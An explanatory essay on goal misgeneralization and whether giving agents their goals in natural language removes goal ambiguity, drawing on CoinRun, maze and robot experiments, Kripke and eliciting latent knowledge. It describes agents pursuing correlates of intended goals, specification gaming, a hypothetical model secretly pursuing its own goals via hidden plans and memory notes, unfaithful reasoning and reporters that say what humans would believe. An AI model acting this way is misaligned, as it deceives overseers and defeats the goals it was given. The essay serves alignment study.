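# Stating an agent's goal in natural language as a remedy for goal ambiguity

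## What reward leaves open, and what it means to give an agent its goal in words

Goal ambiguity arises when the data used to train an artificial agent fit two or more goals equally well. An agent here is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a player in a video game, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model that operates a computer. If getting a coin and reaching the end of the level always went together during training, that training gives no reason to expect the agent to pursue one rather than the other when they later require different actions. An obvious remedy is to tell the agent which goal its designers intend, in a sentence such as "get the coin". Whether this works has to be tested, and depends largely on how the agent learned to treat sentences.

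An agent's policy is a function that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what happens when the agent acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total score. Behaviour cloning uses recordings of what an expert saw and did instead of a reward, and training reduces the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging Language and Action*, their survey of robots that take instructions. Either way, training covers only some situations. A distribution shift occurs when the agent later meets situations of a different kind or in different proportions, such as new maps or familiar objects in unfamiliar places. A good training score is then little guarantee of good performance.

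### A coin, a wall and a yellow line

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple arcade game. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on many different levels so that it could not memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

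The end of the level is a correlate here, meaning a feature or outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training and that an agent can pursue instead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two objectives, U and Ũ, as ambiguous over a set of training environments if they have the same set of optimal policies in each environment. An agent that pursues Ũ perfectly in those environments therefore also scores perfectly on U, and more training in them provides no evidence against Ũ.

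Even "the end of the level" is a guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic (the part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and so guides the policy's training) gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. In a single training run, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, both of which are correlates of reaching the coin rather than the coin itself.

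In CoinRun, the two possible goals are an object and a place. In another experiment by the same group, they were two properties of one object, its color and its shape. An agent was trained in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line, which was in a different place each time. It was then tested in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to reach lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between these goals.

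Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that they did not consistently favour colour over shape. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Which one it uses appears to be arbitrary and can change with the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. When a green line replaced the red one in the test, many agents went for the green line, while others trained by the same procedure went for the yellow gem.

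Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, report the opposite tendency. Among the 12 of their 108 maze agents that had trained to seek only one object, shape tended to guide behaviour in new mazes more than colour did. Agents that had first learned to seek one object and then trained on another kept some of their attraction to the features of the first. So something always resolves the ambiguity, but it may be the image format, the seed or an earlier stage of training, none of which the designer chose in order to specify the goal.

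### Wrong goal, wrong reward, lost ability

In goal misgeneralization, an agent whose training signal was correct competently pursues a correlate of the intended goal in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it through behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent is capable of a task if a little tuning lets it do the task well (they call this part of the definition provisional). Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the agent has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

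One of their examples distinguishes this failure from two others that look similar. An agent in a simulated 3D world must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that takes a wrong order. The agent followed that bot just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a loss of ability, which is usually the milder outcome because an agent that does nothing useful scores near zero, while one that follows the anti-expert scores well below zero.

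The other related problem is specification gaming, in which designers write a reward that fails to capture what they want and the agent exploits the gap. The sphere reward had no such gap, because the agent received it only for correct visits. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high when the agent exploits a faulty reward and low when it misgeneralizes. Rewriting the reward function therefore does not help with goal misgeneralization, at least while the training situations stay the same.

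### Training levels in which the goals come apart

Changing the training situations helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world where an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not. The short episodes contained some evidence that shields were not the goal, because only apples gave reward, but an agent that valued shields still did well enough in them that training did not correct it.

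But the designer has to know which goals to separate. A designer who notices that the coin is always on the right can move it, but would also have to think of the wall and, in the maze, the green channel, and it isn't obvious when that list is complete. Langosco and colleagues expect correlates of the intended goal to be common in any complex environment, and often easier to learn than the goal itself, because they depend on simpler features or occur more often.

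Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a training method that needs no list. It relies on regret, the shortfall of a policy π in a level θ against the best that any policy could do there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Take a mouse that should find cheese but has learned to run to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is. With the cheese in the corner, its regret is zero. With the cheese elsewhere, it may earn nothing where a better policy would earn close to 1.

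Ordinary training maximises average reward over levels. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the levels. Ignoring the cheese in those levels lowers average reward by at most α. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that a corner-seeking mouse can meet that standard if α is no larger than ε. Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret. For a corner-seeking mouse, those are the levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the adversary finds them without any information about corners. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum stays within ε of the best possible performance under any shift to other levels in the same space.

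Experiments in three grid worlds partly support this. Ordinary training misgeneralized in two of them until about 10% of the levels separated the goals; in the third, about 1% was enough. In the cheese-and-corner maze, every regret-based method avoided misgeneralizing at 1%. But an adversary that only replays levels cannot amplify a kind of level that never turns up. Regret is also hard to estimate when the best achievable score is unknown, which made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. The regret-based approach also assumes that designers can train in the separating levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward is correct there. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maze generator but much less so for a household robot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list describing the task to the agent in natural language as one complementary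 approach, and researchers have since tried this on CoinRun itself.

### From words learned by reward to today's agents

An instruction-conditioned policy takes a sentence stating the task as input, along with its observations. An ordinary policy computes π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o, while an instruction-conditioned policy computes π(a | o, l), where l is the sentence. Writing l as an input doesn't guarantee that it affects the policy's actions, since a function can return the same output for every l.

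Terry Winograd's SHRDLU obeyed typed commands in a simulated world in 1972, but only because Winograd had coded the meaning of every word by hand. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) instead used reward to train an agent to learn the words. In their basic experiment, the agent was in a room with two objects and received a one-word instruction that matched the shape, colour, pattern, relative size or shade of only one of them. It received a reward of 1 for picking the right object and −1 for picking the wrong one. The objects varied at random between episodes, so the agent needed the instruction to know which one to pick. With reward alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes. It began to learn when the researchers added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next image or guessing the instruction's words from the current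 view. Agents trained with these extra tasks could later follow instructions that combined colours and shapes in ways they had not met in training.

Researchers later stopped training agents entirely from scratch, first using pretrained representations of words and sentences and then entire pretrained models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that maps images and an instruction to movements. Agents with a similar design now play video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that consists of a Gemini model trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing. Its prompt contains the current instruction, and its output can include reasoning and dialogue as well as keyboard and mouse commands. Such an agent starts with extensive knowledge of language, but its actions may not draw on all of it. According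 to *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026), language serves mainly as a task identifier in most instruction-following robot policies, so a number could do nearly the same job.

### Words as input, as reward and as training material

Giving the policy a sentence as input is only one way to state a goal in words. Yao and colleagues distinguish this from using language for "state evaluation", where a system turns the sentence into a score and the policy learns from the score. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) built an early example of state evaluation in a grid world with 990 possible instructions about where to put coloured blocks. They trained a reward model on pairs of instructions and finished arrangements to predict whether a state fulfilled an instruction, and the agent earned reward whenever the model predicted that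 it did.

The reward model was trained to treat the agent's own states as failures, so as the agent became competent, the model would have learned to classify successes as failures. The researchers therefore discarded the 75% of those states that the model rated most highly. The agent then reached 99.5% success, against 99.9% for the best agent with a hand-programmed reward, though its best performance required more than 100,000 example pairs. The agent also received the instruction as an input, so the same instruction can both define the reward and inform the policy. This division is appealing because the reward model learns what the words require, while the policy learns how to achieve it. *From Language to Goals* (2019) reports that learning a reward from instructions worked better in new environments than learning a policy directly, because the agent could use the reward to keep learning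 there.

Language can also serve as training material. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tasks in which the agent must follow instructions from tasks in which text only helps it learn, such as a game manual that mentions that scorpions are fast. Language models learn mainly from text, so designers can describe the intended goal in training documents without repeating it when the model acts.

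These uses of language affect goal ambiguity differently. An instruction given as input is available to the agent when it chooses an action, and a user can change it. A reward derived from a sentence can leave the same ambiguity as a hand-written one. If a flawless interpreter of "get the coin" had scored the original CoinRun levels, it would have rewarded exactly the same runs as the hand-written reward did, and the ambiguity would have remained. Training documents affect the agent only through what the model retains from them.

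### The conflict test

When an instructed robot does the right thing in a familiar scene, it may be following something that correlates with the instructed task instead of the instruction itself. A conflict test separates the two by making the instruction and the correlate call for different actions. The instructed-task rate is the share of tests in which the agent follows the instruction, and the correlate rate is the share in which it follows the correlate.

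In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test for robots. They kept the scene layouts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and assigned each scene a different task that was feasible there but rare or absent in the robot's training. They label the two outcomes "Faithful" and "Biased", and score each on whether the gripper touches the relevant object and on whether the robot finishes the task. The touch rates can sum to more than 100% because a gripper can touch both objects.

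An agent given its goal in words can still often fail to complete it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped the instructions of a VLA called π0.5 in scenes whose layout had identified the task during training. The robot completed the newly instructed task in 28% of episodes and neither task in 42%, leaving 30% in which it completed the task that the layout suggested. A low completion rate for the instructed task may mean that the agent pursued the correlate or that it lost the ability to do the task, as with the upside-down view in the sphere world. Measuring how often the agent pursues the correlate helps to tell these apart, provided the tester has picked the right correlate. In CoinRun, for example, the agent ran straight through the wall, so a tester who counted only the runs that ended there would have recorded a rate of zero.

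## The argument that a stated goal removes the ambiguity, and the objection that interpretation is learned

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language agents largely avoid goal misgeneralization. A language agent's goal is an English sentence in a text file, so its designers can write down the goal they intend instead of hoping that training produces it.

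### A goal in a text file

A language agent is a program built around a large language model. The program keeps files of sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. It sends the relevant sentences to the model, asks for a plan and carries it out. The argument's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that gives a job, relationships and goals. The program adds the resident's observations to a memory file, and the language model scores them for importance, draws general conclusions from them and drafts a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances. The argument requires only that the program use these sentences as if they were beliefs and desires, whether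 or not they really are.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini trace goal misgeneralization to two kinds of correlation, one of which is between an end and the means to it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys. In test levels with many keys and few chests, the agent opened chests but also collected keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent given the goal of opening chests, and the information that keys open them, to collect only as many keys as it needs, because a model like GPT-4 can work out that extra keys won't open more chests.

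The second kind of correlation holds between properties of the same object, as with the colour and shape of the yellow line in the maze. A designer can tell a language agent which property matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this works even if the two properties always occur together in the agent's first environment.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely heavily on the claim that a stated goal removes the ambiguity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply a chance of about 10% that humans catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence, given that someone builds it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini calculate that language agents would lower this to about 0.05% on one illustrative reading of their argument, and to 1.9% on a more modest one. Some of the reduction comes from the ease of stating goals, and the rest from the ease of reading an agent's plans and stopping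 it in time.

The two agents in the chest example differ in their training as well as in whether they were given an instruction. Langosco and colleagues' agent spent its training picking up scarce keys. The language agent has never earned a reward for a key, so it has no habit for the instruction to overcome. By contrast, an agent told to "get the coin" and then trained on the usual CoinRun levels would have both the instruction and a history of success at running right.

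### Four premises

For agents in general, the argument needs four premises:

1. The instruction affects what the agent does.
2. The agent takes the words to refer to what the speaker meant.
3. It still does so in situations unlike those in its training.
4. Nothing else that the agent learned outweighs the instruction.

An agent instructed to "get the coin" might run past it for several reasons. The agent may ignore the instruction. It may have learned that "coin" refers to the end of the level, or it may recognise coins only where they appeared during training. Or it may process the instruction correctly and run to the right anyway. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the fixes would be different.

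A language agent's program puts the goal into the text from which the model makes its plan, which supports the premise that the instruction affects action. A policy that learns from scratch has to learn to use the instruction, and its training may not encourage this.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their premises about understanding on the common sense of language models, which they think gives a stated goal a clear interpretation across many situations, including new ones. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, argues that some written rules for AI systems are vague or inconsistent from the start, and that even well-formed ones can be interpreted differently from one context to the next.

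Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test their view on an extreme case. A language agent runs a deep-sea submersible, out of contact with its owners, and its task is to extract minerals from the seabed. It meets an unknown form of life that behaves intelligently and is harmed by the mining. They see no reason why the agent couldn't think about these creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". But they concede a real danger that it would keep mining, and they accept that one could call this goal misgeneralization. They reply that a human in the same position might also keep mining.

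That comparison is fair, but the case also shows a problem that a better understanding of words would not remove. The agent may interpret "extract minerals" exactly as its owners did when they wrote it. But the owners had never considered whether they would want minerals despite these consequences, and their sentence doesn't answer that question. A sentence, like a reward, can fit two goals equally well until a situation arises in which the goals differ.

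Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer two objections to the premise that nothing outweighs the instruction. The first is that a future model, which they call GPT-10, might develop goals of its own and, when asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, write a plan that secretly served those goals. They reply that the model would have little opportunity to do this. Its prompts would not indicate that its outputs drive an agent, and it would have no information about the program around it. Its weights would also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. As further precautions, they suggest that developers could keep the planning model at the level of GPT-4 and improve the agent's memory and tools instead, or have an older model grade each plan for danger.

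The second worry is about biased reasoning. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example through a user's remark that the answer was probably (B), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. A language agent's plans could similarly drift from its stated goal for reasons it never writes down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that designers would not give these agents biased prompts, and that they tried to reproduce the error with GPT-4 and could not. But the GPT-4 result covers only one model, and an unbiased prompt is hard to guarantee because the prompt contains whatever the agent has observed, which may include other people's opinions or a scene that strongly suggests another task.

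### The objection that interpretation is learned

The main objection to the argument is that the agent has to learn what the instruction means. A learning system treats an instruction as one more input and learns from finite data how to connect it to behaviour. Several such connections can fit the data equally well, so the ambiguity about goals may return as ambiguity about what the words mean.

The definition of ambiguous objectives extends to interpretations. Let an interpretation be a function I that assigns a goal I(l) to every sentence l, and let each training pair (l, e) consist of a sentence and an environment. Two interpretations I and Ĩ are ambiguous over the training pairs if, for every pair, the goals I(l) and Ĩ(l) have the same optimal policies in e. As with ambiguous objectives, more training on the same pairs then cannot distinguish between them.

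Suppose every CoinRun level comes with the instruction "get the coin", and the coin is always at the far right. The agent could learn that the instruction means "reach the end of the level", which fits this training as well as the intended meaning does, so adding the instruction has not removed the ambiguity. Suppose the designer then adds levels with the instruction "get the gem" and places the gems at random. The agent now has to use the instruction, because always running right no longer works, but it may still interpret "get the coin" as "reach the end of the level". To rule out that interpretation by training on the task, the designer has to move the coin, which would have worked without any language.

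The designer could instead add an explanation, such as "by 'coin' I mean the object, wherever it is", but the agent would then have to interpret the explanation too.

Saul Kripke made this regress famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5, and every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. The person might reply that they learned a general instruction for adding, not just a list of sums, but the sceptic can give that instruction a deviant reading too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Designers who clarify one instruction with another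 are open to the same reply. Their problem is easier than Kripke's in one respect. The sceptic asks whether any fact makes it true that the person meant plus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes as a metaphysical question, not one about how we could know. A designer only needs the agent to continue in the right way. Kripke argues that the greater simplicity of addition does not answer the sceptic, but a learning algorithm that favours simple rules might be all the designer needs.

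Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as the finite history of use. They report that models can add almost perfectly at the number lengths covered in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers, even though the rule for adding stays the same. Of the six remedies they examined from earlier research, many extended the range of numbers the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. These results are evidence that success on familiar cases need not extend to new ones, but they are weaker evidence for the objection about goals. A fall in accuracy looks like lost ability, whereas a model that had learned something like quus would go on competently computing the wrong function.

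In Kripke's own solution, a speaker counts as meaning plus if the speaker's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, and others can correct the speaker when they don't. Barman and colleagues point out that a language model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases. An agent working for a user is somewhat better off, because the user can correct it, but only when the user notices a mistake.

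Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which people can't notice an AI system's mistakes. The system guards a diamond by using a predictor to search for actions whose results look good on camera. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two reporters fit these labels equally well. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the "human simulator" gives the answer that a person would believe after watching the video. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the designers need the answer.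 If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better. So a question in plain English can leave open whether the system reports the truth or what people would believe.

The human simulator is hard to exclude by adjusting the training. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. These are worst-case arguments, in which a counterexample only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, and they say it is not obvious which kind of reporter the training would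 produce.

### What pretraining adds

The best reply to the objection is that a language model learns its words in pretraining, not from the task. The pretraining text is enormously varied, and in it people lose, collect, toss and spend coins. A model that treated "coin" as a word for the right-hand end of something would predict this text badly. By the definition above, pretraining greatly enlarges the set of cases on which two interpretations have to agree, which rules out most of the strange interpretations. Likewise, people constantly write about colour and shape separately, even if the two always coincide in the agent's environment.

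In an example from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. If the designers had told a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, the agent would have had no reason to flip it, because models like GPT-4 already have the information that flipping a brick isn't stacking it. The robot's failure was specification gaming, but the same background knowledge would also rule out many odd readings of an instruction.

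Pretraining on text helps less when an agent must connect words to images and movements. The residents of Smallville received observations and chose actions in text, so they hardly needed this connection. A robot policy has to link "the red brick" to pixels and "put on top" to motor commands, and it learns much of this from demonstrations in a fairly small number of scenes. A word may therefore have only a narrow effect on how the arm moves, even if the language model has learned a rich meaning for it.

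The diamond case is also harder to answer with this reply than the coin case. Ordinary text includes many examples of people being wrong, so a pretrained model has plenty to learn from about the difference between what is true and what people believe. But human-written text contains few correct answers to questions that no human can answer. Further training on human labels may also favour the answer people believe over the true one whenever the labels contain errors.

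Pretraining is therefore good evidence for the premises about understanding, at least for familiar words and for agents that work in text. It is much weaker evidence that nothing outweighs the instruction, because a model can represent the meaning of "get the coin" accurately and still act in ways that some other part of its training made likely.

### A language model that has not trained as an agent

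In defending that last premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model answers requests for plans without any sign that an agent will carry them out, and that its weights do not change in response to how the agent fares. They also assumed that the program around the model turns its text into action.

Inchul Yum's 2024 reply did not challenge this assumption. Yum accepted that language agents would be easier to align, but argued that this would make them more dangerous because malicious people could also control them more easily. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* replies that Yum had not compared the added risk of misuse with the reduced risk of losing control. The two disagree about who would benefit from an agent that does what it is told, but both assume that stating its goal would produce one.

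A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had posted the paper, made a more relevant criticism. Developers already adjusted models like GPT-4 and Claude with reinforcement learning based on human or AI ratings, which changes the weights according to how well the model does on fairly long tasks. The commenter argued that a model trained this way in effect learns that it is part of an agent. The training could also build policies into the weights that generalize badly, which would bring back goal misgeneralization.

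Kirk-Giannini doubted that training on ratings could easily turn a model into an agent. A separate question was whether a model could discover that an agent was using it. A model that answers hundreds of thousands of unrelated users would have to recognise which prompts came from an agent, devise a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan where the model could find it again but people could not. The commenter replied that developers would train separate models for autonomous work and describe the situation to them in the prompt. Kirk-Giannini answered that such a system would be "quite different from a language agent", and that unsafe alternatives did not refute the claim that some language agents are safer.

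This answer protects the argument by narrowing it. It also concentrates on deliberate, secret manipulation, which goal misgeneralization doesn't require. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because of its earlier training, without any hidden plan, and its weights were as fixed during the test as those of a deployed language model. The narrower claim also fits poorly with the same paper's forecast that developers would widely adopt language agents, and the paper's low estimates of the risk of catastrophe partly depend on that forecast.

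Developers have since done what the commenter expected. They use reinforcement learning to train language models to complete long tasks with tools, and the model's instructions often describe it as an agent. Such a model still has the word meanings it learned in pretraining, but it has also been rewarded for finishing tasks. It can learn to pursue whatever regularly accompanied success in those tasks, and this can conflict with following the instruction.

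## When training gives an agent a reason to use the instruction

A language agent's program puts the goal into its planning, but an agent that learns from demonstrations or reward has to learn to use its instruction. How much it gains by doing so depends on the training data. If the scene already shows which task to do, the instruction can hardly improve the agent's training score.

### How much an instruction can be worth

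Information theory sets a limit on this gain. The entropy of something unknown, written H, measures how uncertain it is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a known result has an entropy of 0. Let s be the scene, l the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. H(l | s) is the average uncertainty about the instruction for someone who can see the scene, and H(l | s, a) is what remains once they have also seen the action. The difference is the conditional mutual information between action and instruction:

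I(a; l | s) = H(l | s) − H(l | s, a)

If it is zero, watching the demonstrator gives no clue to the instruction that the scene had not already given. The last term is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit:

I(a; l | s) ≤ H(l | s)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity also equals H(a | s) − H(a | s, l), the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. Behaviour cloning commonly penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. The lowest possible average penalty is H(a | s, l) for a policy that uses both the scene and the instruction, and H(a | s) for one that uses only the scene. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest possible average penalty by I(a; l | s), which can't exceed H(l | s).

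Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive this result for robot policies. If H(l | s) is at most some small number ε, a policy that uses only the camera images can come within ε of the best possible loss. This policy is also simpler, so they expect training to produce it. They think ε is small in most robot datasets because a demonstration contains many camera frames but only one sentence, and a frame showing a drawer usually comes with an instruction about the drawer. Frames that fit two instructions are rare, because even when two tasks start from the same scene, the arm soon moves towards one object, and the image then shows which task it is doing. The instruction matters only in the first moments, which contribute little to the average loss but determine which task the robot does.

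*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound, and both groups use it to design training methods that strengthen the effect of the instruction. When the scene determines the instruction, so that H(l | s) is exactly zero, a policy that uses the instruction can have the same loss as one that ignores it. Training then doesn't favor either policy, just as it doesn't favor the coin or the wall. *LangForce* concludes that a model in this situation can't learn any dependence of action on instruction beyond what the scene already supplies, which is too strong. A pretrained model might start out responsive to words and stay that way, though the task data would do nothing to make it responsive or keep it so.

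### Constant, predictable and independent instructions

If every CoinRun level comes with the sentence "get the coin", H(l | s) is zero and the instruction adds no information, however clear its wording. The agent also never receives any other sentence during training, so a new instruction at test time could have any effect or none.

Instructions that change from one demonstration to the next can add just as little information. If a robot always sees a cabinet when told to "open the cabinet" and a bottle when told to "pick up the bottle", it can do both tasks from the picture alone. The instruction adds its full information, H(l), only when it varies independently of the scene. Hermann and colleagues came close to this by building rooms where either of the two objects could be the right one.

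Lian and colleagues tested this difference by training a policy on the LIBERO robot tasks without instructions. In three of the four groups of tasks, each scene goes with a single task, and the policy succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92% to 98.8% for a policy with instructions. In the fourth group, ten tasks share one arrangement of objects. There the policy without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of trials, about what it would get by picking a task at random, compared with 97.4% with instructions. The instruction was almost dispensable in the first three groups, but that alone doesn't prove that a policy given instructions will ignore them. However, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that five VLAs encoded the prompt internally and used it only when the scene didn't determine the task.

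A high H(l | s) does not guarantee that the agent has a reason to use the instruction either, because it is only an upper limit on the mutual information between instruction and action. Suppose a designer writes "get the coin" in eight different ways and assigns the versions to levels at random. H(l | s) is then 3 bits. But the demonstrator acts the same way whatever the wording, so the action does not reveal the version. H(l | s, a) is also 3 bits, and the mutual information is zero. Such rewording may help an agent cope with new phrasings later, but the agent has a reason to use the instruction only if different instructions call for different actions in the same scene.

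### A scene with two tasks

Real datasets often fall between these cases. Take a scene with a bowl, a stove and a drawer. In 95% of the demonstrations the bowl goes on the stove (task A), and in 5% it goes in the drawer (task B). The entropy of the instruction is

H(l | s) = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The rare instruction carries 4.3 bits, but it comes so seldom that it adds little to the average. With an even split, the entropy would be 1 bit. The table shows how much the policy loses by ignoring the instruction for several splits, assuming that it always does task A without error and gets the same mix of tasks as in training.

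| Share of task A | Most the instruction can be worth | Success rate when always doing A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 99% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

A cloned policy might instead reproduce the mix, doing A at random 95% of the time and B the rest. It would succeed in 0.95² + 0.05² of cases, or 90.5%. Both this policy and one that always does A look competent on a test that resembles their training. When instructed to do B, the policy that always does A fails every time, and the mixed policy fails 95% of the time. A conflict test made up of B instructions would expose both, while an ordinary test would suggest that the robot needed slightly more training.

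The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies here if the share of task B replaces the share of levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Training that stops anywhere within 5% of the best average reward can produce a policy that always does A. The loss in average reward from ignoring the instruction is even smaller over a whole dataset. If one scene in ten has a 95-to-5 split and the others have one task each, the instruction adds at most 0.029 bits of information on average, and ignoring it lowers success by half a percentage point.

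This evidence doesn't show how large the loss of reward has to be before an agent learns to avoid it. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share of levels that had to separate the goals varied from game to game, so a 5% share of task B might be enough for one robot and too little for another.

An even split would make the agent use the words but not determine what they refer to. If an instruction names either a coin that is always at the right end of the level or a gem that is always at the left, an agent that starts in the middle can score perfectly by treating "coin" as "right" and "gem" as "left". Replacing the two instructions with the numbers 1 and 2 would leave every entropy unchanged, because mutual information depends only on how often each instruction occurs with each action.

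### The same sentence on every level

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (2023), Kim, Seo and colleagues tested a constant instruction in CoinRun and two mazes from Langosco and colleagues. They used rewards to train expert agents, recorded 500 of their runs in CoinRun and 1,000 in the mazes, and trained new policies to copy the recordings. In CoinRun, the text was always "The goal is to collect the coin", and the coin was always at the far right. In Maze I, the text named a yellow cheese, which was always in the top-right corner. In Maze II, the maze with the yellow diagonal line, the text was "Navigate a maze to collect the line".

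The tests used new levels in which the coin and the cheese were in random places, and Maze II contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Two further tests also changed the instruction. In one, policies trained on the coin had to "collect the blue gem", with a blue gem at a random spot in place of the coin. In the other, policies trained in Maze II had to collect "the red diagonal line" in mazes that also held a yellow gem and a red straight line.

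The text-conditioned policy, InstructRL, receives features of the image and the text from an encoder that other researchers had pretrained on both, so it did not have to learn English from the game. Even so, it often failed to collect the moved coin and went to the end of the level, as agents without any instruction do. Kim and colleagues compared it with policies guided by a score of how well each image matches the text. The table shows each policy's success rate as a percentage of the rate achieved by an expert trained on the test levels. A dash means that Kim and colleagues report the result only in a bar chart.

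| Test | Text as input | Image-text score | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | – | 63% | 72% |
| Maze I, cheese moved | – | – | 36% |
| Maze II, red line and yellow gem | – | – | 41% |
| CoinRun, blue gem | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Maze with three objects | 21% | 33% | 38% |

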